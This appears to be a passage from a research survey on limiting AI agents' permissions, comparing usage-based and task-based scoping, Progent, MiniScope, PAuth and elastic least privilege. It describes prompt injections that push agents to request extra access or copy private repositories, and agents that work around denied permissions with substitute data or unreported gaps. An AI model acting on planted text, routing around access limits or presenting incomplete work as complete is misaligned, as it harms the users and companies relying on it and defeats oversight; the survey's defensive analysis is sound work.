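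Requiring a fixed order of steps caused the most trouble. When Shavit dropped that requirement and let the agent look up the user's own data freely, the share of tasks with a flagged action fell to 27.6%, and the system blocked an action outright in only 8.8%. These limits came from the request, not from anyone's history, but a limit based on history should behave similarly because each extra detail it copies from the record can exclude more legitimate work.

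### From single permissions to whole tasks

A task can fail for lack of a single permission, so even high coverage of individual permissions can leave many tasks blocked. Suppose a task needs k permissions and the user's record covers each with probability p, independently of the others. The agent then has everything it needs with probability

p^k.

| Coverage of each permission (p) | 5 permissions | 10 permissions | 20 permissions |
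|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

At 95% coverage, nearly two thirds of tasks that need 20 permissions would be blocked. For 90% of them to be allowed, coverage would have to reach about 99.5%. Defining permissions more narrowly can increase the number a task needs, and narrower permissions are less likely to appear in the record of past use. An agent that compares 300 invoices needs one permission if the unit is "read invoices" and 300 if each invoice counts separately.

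The 36% figure assumes that each permission appears in the record independently, which is a poor assumption because people use permissions in groups. Someone who works in the ledger uses a dozen ledger permissions, while other people use none of them. If all 20 permissions always appeared in the record together or not at all, 95% of tasks would go through. If they fell into four such groups, one for each system the task involves, and the groups were independent of each other, 81% would go through (0.95⁴).

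The result can also be worse than independence suggests. Imagine that every task combines 19 everyday permissions with one that the user has never exercised. Coverage is still 95%, and every task is blocked. In general, when each permission has the same coverage, the share of tasks that go through lies between

1 − k(1 − p), or zero if that is negative, and p.

For p = 0.99 and k = 10, this gives a fairly narrow range of 90% to 99%. For p = 0.95 and k = 20, the range is 0% to 95%, so the average coverage is almost useless for predicting how many tasks will fail. The pessimistic case is plausible for agents if people tend to delegate jobs that involve something unusual.

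The forecasting studies of human users can't supply p, the chance that a policy allows each permission a task needs, because their rates count repeated requests rather than distinct permissions. A task might make 1,000 requests using 20 permissions, under a policy that allows 99.9% of requests. Counting permissions (k = 20) gives a 98% chance of success, while counting requests (k = 1,000) gives 37%. Neither figure is right, because the refused 0.1% may all involve one rare permission. The rates also cover only what people went on to do themselves, so they leave out the recordings that the head of support never played.

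The formula also ignores alternative plans, which may let the agent do the job with the permissions it already has.

### Limits learned from an agent's own runs

*AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test, but it derives limits from the agent's past behaviour instead of the user's. It covers two applications, one that researches a topic and emails a summary and another that diagnoses computer faults. The researchers ran 60 ordinary requests through each, used software to derive rules from the logs, and then tried 40 more ordinary requests.

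The rules wrongly rejected eight of the 80 new requests, or 10%. With a sample this small, the true rate for these applications could plausibly be from about 5% to 19%. The rules also flagged six runs in which the language model had made a mistake, such as inventing a file name. Abaev and colleagues reasonably don't count those as wrongful rejections.

Four of the eight rejected requests involved unusually long inputs or processing times, and the other four departed from the workflows in the earlier runs. A plain list of permissions restricts neither length nor order, so it might have rejected fewer requests. But the test was easy in other ways. The new requests differed from the first 60 only in details such as the topic, year or email address. The record also came from the agent itself, so the agent was unlikely to need a technical method missing from it. A general-purpose assistant serving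 the head of support would handle a much wider range of tasks.

Limits based on past behaviour can be ones that nobody wanted. One of the rules let an agent read files only between 7:33 in the morning and 8:25 in the evening, the hours the software had learned from the logs, so the agent couldn't work overnight. The rule was also looser than intended. Abaev and colleagues describe it as restricting the agent to certain text files in two folders, but the last part of its pattern matches almost any text file in any folder.

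When software generalised rules from logs, more history made the rules stricter. A rule based on ten runs accepted any text as input, while one based on 60 runs was far more specific. Under plain usage-based scoping, by contrast, a longer record can only add permissions. A company that lets software generalise from its logs therefore can't assume that a longer record will mean fewer refusals.

Okta, an identity-software company, has published a chart based on 10,000 simulated attack runs. In the chart, agents become more useful and more exposed to attack as they gain access to more services. This is a vendor's model, and Okta doesn't explain how the simulation measured usefulness. The chart can't be used to estimate how many legitimate tasks a particular limit would block.

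### What agents do after a refusal

An agent that lacks a permission can stop, ask for it or look for another route. The best evidence on whether agents look for another route comes from *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks. The agents worked first without restrictions and then under limits like those of a cautious company, with no administrator rights, no ability to change system folders, and access to only about 205 approved internet domains. Nobody told them about the limits, so they found out when something failed.

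Under the strictest limits, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points for all 12 agents. The limits made seven tasks impossible. For another 32, the benchmark's solution no longer worked, but the researchers could write one that did. On those 32 tasks, the agents' average success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the 50 tasks where the benchmark's solution still worked, it fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, a drop that may be due to chance.

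Agents often found another way to do a task when the limits blocked the usual one. The standard solutions relied on 21 domains that were not on the approved list, yet the internet restriction alone made only one task impossible, because equivalent software was available elsewhere. Counting refused connections would therefore greatly overestimate how much work the restriction prevented.

Davidovich and colleagues ran one agent 100 times on each of two tasks, with and without the limits. The limits roughly tripled the median cost of both tasks. Success stayed at 84% on one task but fell from 90% to 29% on the other. Almost all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as rebuilding tools from source code or using substitute data. Substitute data may be harmless in a programming exercise, but an agent that used it in a company's accounts could produce a false report.

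Agents rarely gave up early. Among the 82 tasks that remained possible, early stops rose only from 2.4% to 2.7% of runs, while timeouts rose from 12.0% to 16.4% and wrong solutions from 12.8% to 15.5%. In runs that hit the internet limit, agents were refused an average of 10.5 times. In the earlier tool-choice tests, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually reported the errors and stopped when tools failed.

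An agent denied access to a source may have fewer alternatives in office work than in programming. A software package is often available from several places, but a company may keep its archive of closed financial years in only one. An agent that can't open that archive might give an answer that looks complete but isn't, as the invoice analyst's agent could. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) is a benchmark for this situation, in which authorisation limits the evidence an agent can retrieve.

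Telling the agent what it may do could prevent some of this. In *SudoBench* (2026), a test of how models handle authorisation, some versions of the prompt list the resources the requester may read or change, and the model must refuse anything outside that list. An invoice agent with such a list could say at the start that it can't check earlier years. But a model that misreads the list may refuse work that the company has authorised.

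### Asking for the right permission

An agent that asks for more access has to know what it needs. Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* by asking models to specify which files each of 120 command-line tasks would have to read, change or run. Leading models often omitted access that the task required and included access that it didn't, some of it sensitive. Making a model include more or less access overall can't correct both errors.

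More reasoning didn't fix the problem either. It only made each model more consistent in its own kind of mistake. Splitting the job into two steps worked better. The model first simulated the task and listed everything it might touch, then checked whether each item was justified. Yan and colleagues report that this improved success on tasks involving sensitive files by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict.

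The errors also occur when models choose from far fewer permissions. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* tested models on 100 tasks at a fictional company with 15 broad permissions. Claude Haiku 4.5 omitted a necessary permission in 11% of tasks and granted an unnecessary one in 42%. A smaller model trained for the job omitted a necessary permission in 21% and granted an unnecessary one in 23%. Its omissions were spread almost evenly over 12 permissions, so no simple exception would have fixed them.

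Models do better when they can choose permissions from a list. The study of Google's and Microsoft's permission tables offered six leading models sets of permissions that were each enough for a task. In 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, they chose a set that didn't contain a smaller sufficient one. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of the study's risk measures. These results suggest that working out what a task needs is harder than choosing among known options, so a company might get better requests by showing the agent which grants would be enough.

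### A replay experiment

A company could test premise 5 by comparing real agent tasks with their users' earlier logs. The test would need employees whose agents already have inherited authority, because tighter limits would hide some of the work people want done. It would also need logs of each employee's own activity, kept separate from the agent's, for at least 13 months before the tasks began.

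1. Collect every task the employees delegate during a period that includes a year-end, and record the permissions the agent uses.
2. Find out which of those permissions each task needs.
3. Calculate what the user had exercised as of the moment she assigned the task, using windows of 30, 90, 180 and 395 days. For each window, try several units, from whole applications down to individual records.
4. Count the tasks with a missing permission, the approval requests needed to supply what is missing, and the idle permissions the agent would still hold.
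5. Run the apparently blocked tasks again in a copy of the company's systems, with the limit enforced, to see whether the agent finds another route.

*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful method for the second step. Its software removes one permission at a time and repeats the task in a restricted environment. If the result still passes its tests, the permission was unnecessary for that task. When two permissions can replace each other, removing either one alone leaves the task working, so both look unnecessary, but removing both would break it. The company should therefore keep each successful removal in place while it tests the next.

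The fifth step is necessary because a replay can't show how an agent would have reacted. Shavit acknowledges a similar weakness in that study's attack figures, which are based on the assumption that an agent whose action is withheld doesn't find another way. The tests must also accept any route that gives the right result. In one of Davidovich and colleagues' tasks, the original test checked only one location for a tool and failed every restricted run. When they changed the test to also accept a copy in the agent's own workspace, 80.6% of those runs passed.

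The company should count each task once, however many requests it makes, and report the four mismatches separately. A 5% failure rate would be tolerable if the failures were small tasks that the user could finish herself, but not if they included most of the year-end close. The company should also count wrong answers that the agent presents as complete. It should count approval requests separately because an agent that discovers five missing permissions one by one interrupts its user five times, whereas one that plans ahead can ask once.

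About 1,000 tasks would be enough to measure a 10% failure rate to within two percentage points if the tasks were independent. But one person's tasks resemble one another, so recruiting 200 employees with five tasks each would be better than recruiting 20 with 50 each.

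## Combining past use with task limits and approval

Task-based scoping, the main alternative to usage-based scoping, uses the request an agent receives to estimate which permissions it needs. An agent can then open an archive its user has not touched for months if the task requires it, but it cannot make payments when she only asks it to read invoices. Researchers have built several such systems, none of which uses the user's history. They differ in who makes the estimate and what happens when it is wrong. Past use could still play a smaller role alongside them by determining which permissions an agent gets without asking for approval.

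### Progent's rules for each request

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools and checks every call against a list of rules. A rule names a tool and can restrict the details of the call, for example by allowing Slack messages only to Alice. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything an outsider could have planted. As the agent works, the model may propose changes. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the old rules P with the proposed rules P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, Progent applies the change automatically only when

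A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. Planted text may lead the model to propose an expansion, but the expansion can't take effect unnoticed.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data. Attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On a similar benchmark called ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents finished about as many legitimate tasks as before, though some models finished slightly fewer. The tests approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the low attack rates did not depend on users being careful. However, the AgentDojo agents could use non-sensitive read-only tools freely, and the researchers left out two attacks that only steer the agent towards a different hotel, which permission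 limits can't prevent.

Only 6% of the rule changes on AgentDojo were expansions, which suggests a light burden on users. The share of tasks that would interrupt a user is probably higher than 6%, because one task can involve several changes.

When a request is vague, the main permission decisions have to wait until the agent has started work. If a user tells her agent to do whatever Alice's email asks, the first rules can allow little more than a search for the email. If the email asks for a summary of the inbox to be posted to Slack, Progent must then request permission to read mail and post messages, and the user has to judge whether Alice really wanted that. If the model interprets an ambiguous request broadly, Progent may allow too much from the start. Shi and colleagues also assume that the user's request is harmless, but a user who pastes an attacker's text into it could authorise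 the attack.

### MiniScope's search for the smallest scopes

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, keep language models out of the calculation. The agent submits a plan that lists the calls it intends to make to services such as Gmail. MiniScope looks up which OAuth scopes authorise each call and finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan. The cost of a scope is the number of different calls it authorises. With x_v equal to 1 if MiniScope chooses scope v and 0 if it doesn't, it minimises

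Σ cost(v) × x_v

while making sure that the chosen scopes authorise every call in the plan.

Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately would not always minimise the total number of calls authorised. Suppose a plan contains two calls. Each has its own scope that authorises four calls, but a third scope authorises both, plus three others. The two separate scopes add up to eight authorised calls, while the shared one authorises five. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* points out that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the set of scopes with the lowest total is unique. Their measure also counts deleting mail the same as reading it, although a company could substitute its own weights.

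In MiniScope, the agent starts with no permissions. When a plan requires new scopes, the user can refuse them or allow them once, for the session, or always. MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent and checks each call before passing it on.

Zhu and colleagues measured the size of the permissions, the delay and the burden on users, but not attack success or task completion. When they asked leading models, rather than MiniScope, to choose the scopes, the models chose the minimum set 70% to 83% of the time. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time. In a simulated three months of Gmail use, it asked for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on the user's habits. Zhu and colleagues also checked the ready-made connections in ChatGPT and Claude. ChatGPT's Gmail connection was advertised only for reading, but it requested scopes covering 50 kinds of call,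 including deletion, when 32 would have been enough.

MiniScope never interprets the user's request. If the request is vague, the agent's plan supplies the missing details, and the user has to judge the scopes that the plan requires. If planted text makes the agent add a deletion, MiniScope prompts the user to approve a broader scope, and an attentive user can refuse. But if she has already allowed a scope that covers the attacker's call, MiniScope lets the call through. A user who always chooses "always allow" soon stops seeing prompts, because the agent keeps every scope she has approved. This is a kind of usage-based scoping in which permissions accumulate from the agent's requests and only the user can revoke them.

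### Authorising exact operations

PAuth treats a user's request as permission for particular operations. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to pay a quarter of her balance at one bank from an account at another. Each bank uses a language model to turn the request into a formula for the calls it should expect. The bank that holds the balance signs the balance figure so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, a payment of $100 to the right account goes through, but a payment of $101 triggers a question to the user.

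Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks. As originally worded, 71 went through without a question. The other 29 did not, because they left out details or referred to a file the agent had not yet read. When the researchers spelled out the missing details, all 100 went through. PAuth also stopped all 634 calls that departed from the task, for instance by changing an amount or a recipient. Because they replayed correct sequences of calls, these figures don't measure how often a working agent would finish the tasks.

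PAuth depends on an unambiguous request that the user has read carefully. That is hard to ensure when, as Sharma and colleagues suggest, the agent fills in the details before submitting the request. The agent might copy an account number from a forged letter, and if the user didn't notice, the banks would treat the payment as authorised.

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) filters the agent's tools at each step and checks its calls, so the system should depend less on a complete description at the outset. It reports far fewer successful attacks on AgentDojo with high task performance, and the defence also held up when attackers tampered with tool descriptions.

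*What Can One Bad Tool Call Destroy?* is one of the few papers to measure how much restricting an agent's permissions interferes with legitimate work. Its BlastGuard system, which also derives permissions from what the user intends, retained 87.5% of benign task utility in a pilot with 80 scenarios. A bank might accept losing an eighth of an agent's usefulness, but the loss would annoy most office workers.

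### Elastic least privilege

Any estimate made at the start of a task will sometimes be wrong, so an agent needs an orderly way to gain access and give it back. Parkinson and colleagues proposed one in October 2026 under the name of elastic least privilege. It has five parts:

1. The agent has a baseline, a small set of permissions that it holds all the time at no cost.
2. Its owner sets an envelope, the most it may hold unless the owner changes the policy.
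3. The company forbids dangerous combinations, such as the three properties in Meta's Rule of Two. The restriction outlasts the permissions, so an agent can't read private code, give up that access and then publish the code.
4. Every permission beyond the baseline expires. In the example settings, the agent can hold a read permission for up to 60 minutes and a write permission for up to 20.
5. Extra permissions use up a budget for each minute the agent holds them. The budget refills slowly, and if it runs out, the agent drops back to its baseline.

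The charge is

cost per minute = s × Σ(h × w).

The weight w is again 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The multiplier s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. It is 1.5 when the session has one of the three properties in the Rule of Two and 3 when it has two. The system always refuses a request that would add the third. The factor h penalizes repeated requests. It starts at 1 and increases with each recent request, but the effect of each request halves every 30 minutes.

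Parkinson and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent repairing a failing build in a public repository. The session already has one property, untrusted input, because the agent reads issues that anyone can post. Reading the code therefore uses 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository adds a second property, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3), or 12.

An agent that requests permissions in stages reads for six minutes and accumulates 9 units. It then gets write access too and holds both permissions for another six minutes. Because this is its second request, the rate is about 14 units a minute, which adds 84 units and brings the total to 93. An agent that requests both permissions at the start and keeps them for 20 minutes accumulates 240 units.

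Most of that gap comes from giving access back early. An agent that asked for both at the outset but released them after the same 12 minutes would have a total of 144 units, so early release accounts for 96 of the 147 units saved and asking in stages for the other 51.

In a second example, modelled on the GitHub case, planted text makes an agent request one private repository after another. The charge climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute, until the agent has too few units left for a ninth repository. By then it has access to eight, and it keeps each for 11 to 18 minutes, long enough to copy them. The rule against the combination, rather than the charge, prevents the agent from publishing the code.

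Elastic least privilege is a proposal that nobody has tested empirically. Parkinson and colleagues chose the simulation's settings to make the model's behaviour visible, and they warn against treating its output as an empirical result. The biggest uncertainty is whether agents would economise when they see the prices. In a separate experiment by the same researchers, labels showing each tool's power often only delayed the use of a powerful one. The scheme could also obstruct honest work. An attacker could exhaust an agent's budget, and someone who wants to move private code into a public repository would need a special exception.

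### A rule that gives past use a limited part

These designs suggest a combined rule. Let G again be the user's granted access and E(w) the access she exercised in the observation window, and let T be the permissions that a task-based system estimates the request needs. The agent starts with

H₀ = E(w) ∩ T.

If it needs anything else in G, it asks for temporary approval. Let A be the permissions that someone has approved and that have not yet expired. Then at any moment the agent holds

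H = H₀ ∪ A, where A ⊆ G.

The company can also forbid certain combinations of permissions, whatever the user has done in the past, because a series of approvals that each look harmless can add up to a dangerous set. Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources on agent authorisation and counted limiting this accumulation among the main unsolved problems.

Under this rule, the agent's authority still comes from the grant, and past use decides only what the agent gets without asking. Past use is needed because T will sometimes be wrong; otherwise the agent could start with everything in T that its user holds. When T is wrong, E(w) limits what the agent receives unnoticed. For example, if the model wrongly lists deleting payment records as necessary for a search for double payments, the invoice analyst's agent has to ask for that permission because she has never deleted any. The protection is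 only partial, because if the model wrongly includes changing bank details and she did that last month, her agent gets the permission at once.

Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* outlines a similar rule with role-based limits, a classifier that reads the task, and forbidden combinations. The rule does not draw on the user's history, and nobody appears to have tested a version that does.

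### The analyst's eighth permission

The invoice analyst has recently used 20 permissions, including seven of the eight she needs to search for double payments. The eighth gives access to the archive of closed financial years.

| Arrangement | Permissions the agent holds | Idle during the task | Needed but missing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Usage-based scoping | 20 | 13 | 1 |
| Combined rule at the start | 7 | 0 | 1 |
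| Combined rule after approval | 8 | 0 | 0 |

If the estimate lists all eight permissions, the system can detect before work begins that she hasn't used the archive recently. It asks her to let the agent read that supplier's closed invoices for 30 minutes. She can agree because the company has already given her this access. If she is away, the agent can check the current year and report that it has not checked earlier years.

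If the estimate omits the archive, the agent discovers partway through the task that it needs access and asks then. Either way, the system should use its own records to describe the task and the permission in the request. Parkinson and colleagues recommend this because planted text can shape the agent's explanation of why it needs more access.

The rule could still lead to too many requests. If each permission a task needs has a 95% chance of being in her history, independently of the others, then about 34% of tasks that need eight permissions would require a request (1 − 0.95⁸). Users of one coding agent approved 93% of its prompts, so users would give many of these requests little thought. Requesting all missing permissions at once would help, as would letting agents read low-risk material anywhere in G without a request. The latter would also spare a new employee, who has no history, from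 approving every trivial step.

Past use covers four kinds of work badly, such as analysing recordings nobody had time to play. For these, the rule lets the agent ask for approval where it would otherwise be refused, which helps only if somebody is there to answer.

A vague request such as "Sort out our supplier payments" could produce an estimate that covers all 20 of the analyst's recent permissions, so filtering by past use would remove none of them. The agent should find out what she means before it is allowed to change anything. Planted text is less of a problem at the start if the system derives T only from her words, as Progent does. Later, it can still lead the agent to request approval or misuse a tool it already has, so the rule also needs limits on details such as who receives a payment.

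### When the agent's actions enter the log

The combined rule goes wrong over time if the log doesn't separate the agent's actions from the user's. Suppose the analyst approves access to the archive for 30 minutes on January 10, and the log records the agent's visit as hers. The archive is now part of her exercised access, so until April 10 her agent can open it without asking for any task that seems to call for it. If the agent does so on March 20, the permission extends to June 18. Repeated visits can make both a half-hour approval and access that the agent misused permanent.

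*CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call from maintaining least privilege over the whole life of a grant. Here, every call might pass its check while the agent's permissions keep growing. To prevent this, the company should count only the user's own actions towards E(w), and record approved extensions separately with their expiry times.

Basing the limits on the agent's own log creates the opposite danger. Suppose the company checks every 90 days and removes any permission the agent hasn't used since the last review. If the agent needs a permission at random times, about once a month on average, the chance of no use in one period is about 5%, and the chance of losing the permission within four reviews is about 18%. For a permission it needs about once a quarter, the chance of losing it within four reviews is 84%. The agent can't use a permission it has lost, so its log will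 never contain the use that would justify restoring it. The user's history doesn't have this flaw, because she keeps her own access and her later use is still recorded.

Relying on her history has a different flaw, because an idle agent keeps its permissions for as long as she keeps working. Idle agents may be common. Pogorelec (2026), in *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, reports that 76% of the enabled agents Arrakis Security examined at its customers had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180. Outsiders could still start about a quarter of the dormant ones. Arrakis sells protection against such problems, and some of the agents may run only once every three months. Still, an agent's permissions should probably lapse after it has been idle for some time, even if its user is still working, and be restored when she confirms that she still wants the agent.

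The agent's log is more useful as material for a person to review. In *The Agent Access Model*, an article on Cloudflare's blog, Silverlock proposes regularly comparing each type of task with records of its actual runs. If a permission has gone unused across many successful runs, the system suggests removing it. If refusals repeatedly coincide with failed work, and both the task's definition and the resource's owner support the access, the system suggests adding the permission. A policy owner decides whether to make the change, which applies only to future tasks. Silverlock warns that repeated refusals alone are weak evidence, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine. An unused permission may also be there for a rare recovery.

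Parkinson and colleagues propose a rule that counts how often an agent borrows the same permission, and it also leaves the final decision to the owner. They add that a series of individually reasonable additions can still give an agent too much access, so the owner should review the whole list of permissions and not just the latest change.

### Advice from AWS, Microsoft and Cloudflare

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends generating policies from what the agent's role has actually done, and setting a fixed maximum that the role can't exceed even if someone changes its policy. Separately, the agent sends information about the user with each call, and the service checks it against what the user is allowed to do, regardless of the user's past behaviour.

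| Source | Basis for the agent's permissions | Extra access during a task | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | The agent role's past activity, within a fixed maximum | Temporary, with automatic removal | Review every quarter |
| Microsoft | Small roles built around single tasks | Temporary, then back to the baseline | Regular reviews, and new approval when the work changes |
| Silverlock | An approved task template, within the user's authority | None without a new task | Proposals from agents' logs, for future tasks only |

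AWS also says to start an agent with no permissions and add only what each task requires. It warns against expanding access after an agent reports an error unless someone has first investigated whether the request was legitimate. It recommends credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes.

Microsoft focuses more on how roles are divided. It suggests roles as small as "create a draft ticket", with separate roles for gathering evidence and acting on it. According to *Incomparable Minima*, the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, similarly recommends that agents start with minimal scopes and request more when they need them.

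Silverlock is stricter than the combined rule. An approval can release an action that the task's limits already include, but it can't widen those limits. After an agent reads protected data, the system also removes some of its abilities, such as contacting outside services, until the task ends. If the template for the analyst's task had left out the archive, she would have to start a new task with a template that included it. That is safer than adding permissions to an agent that may already have read planted instructions, but the new agent might have to repeat much of the search.
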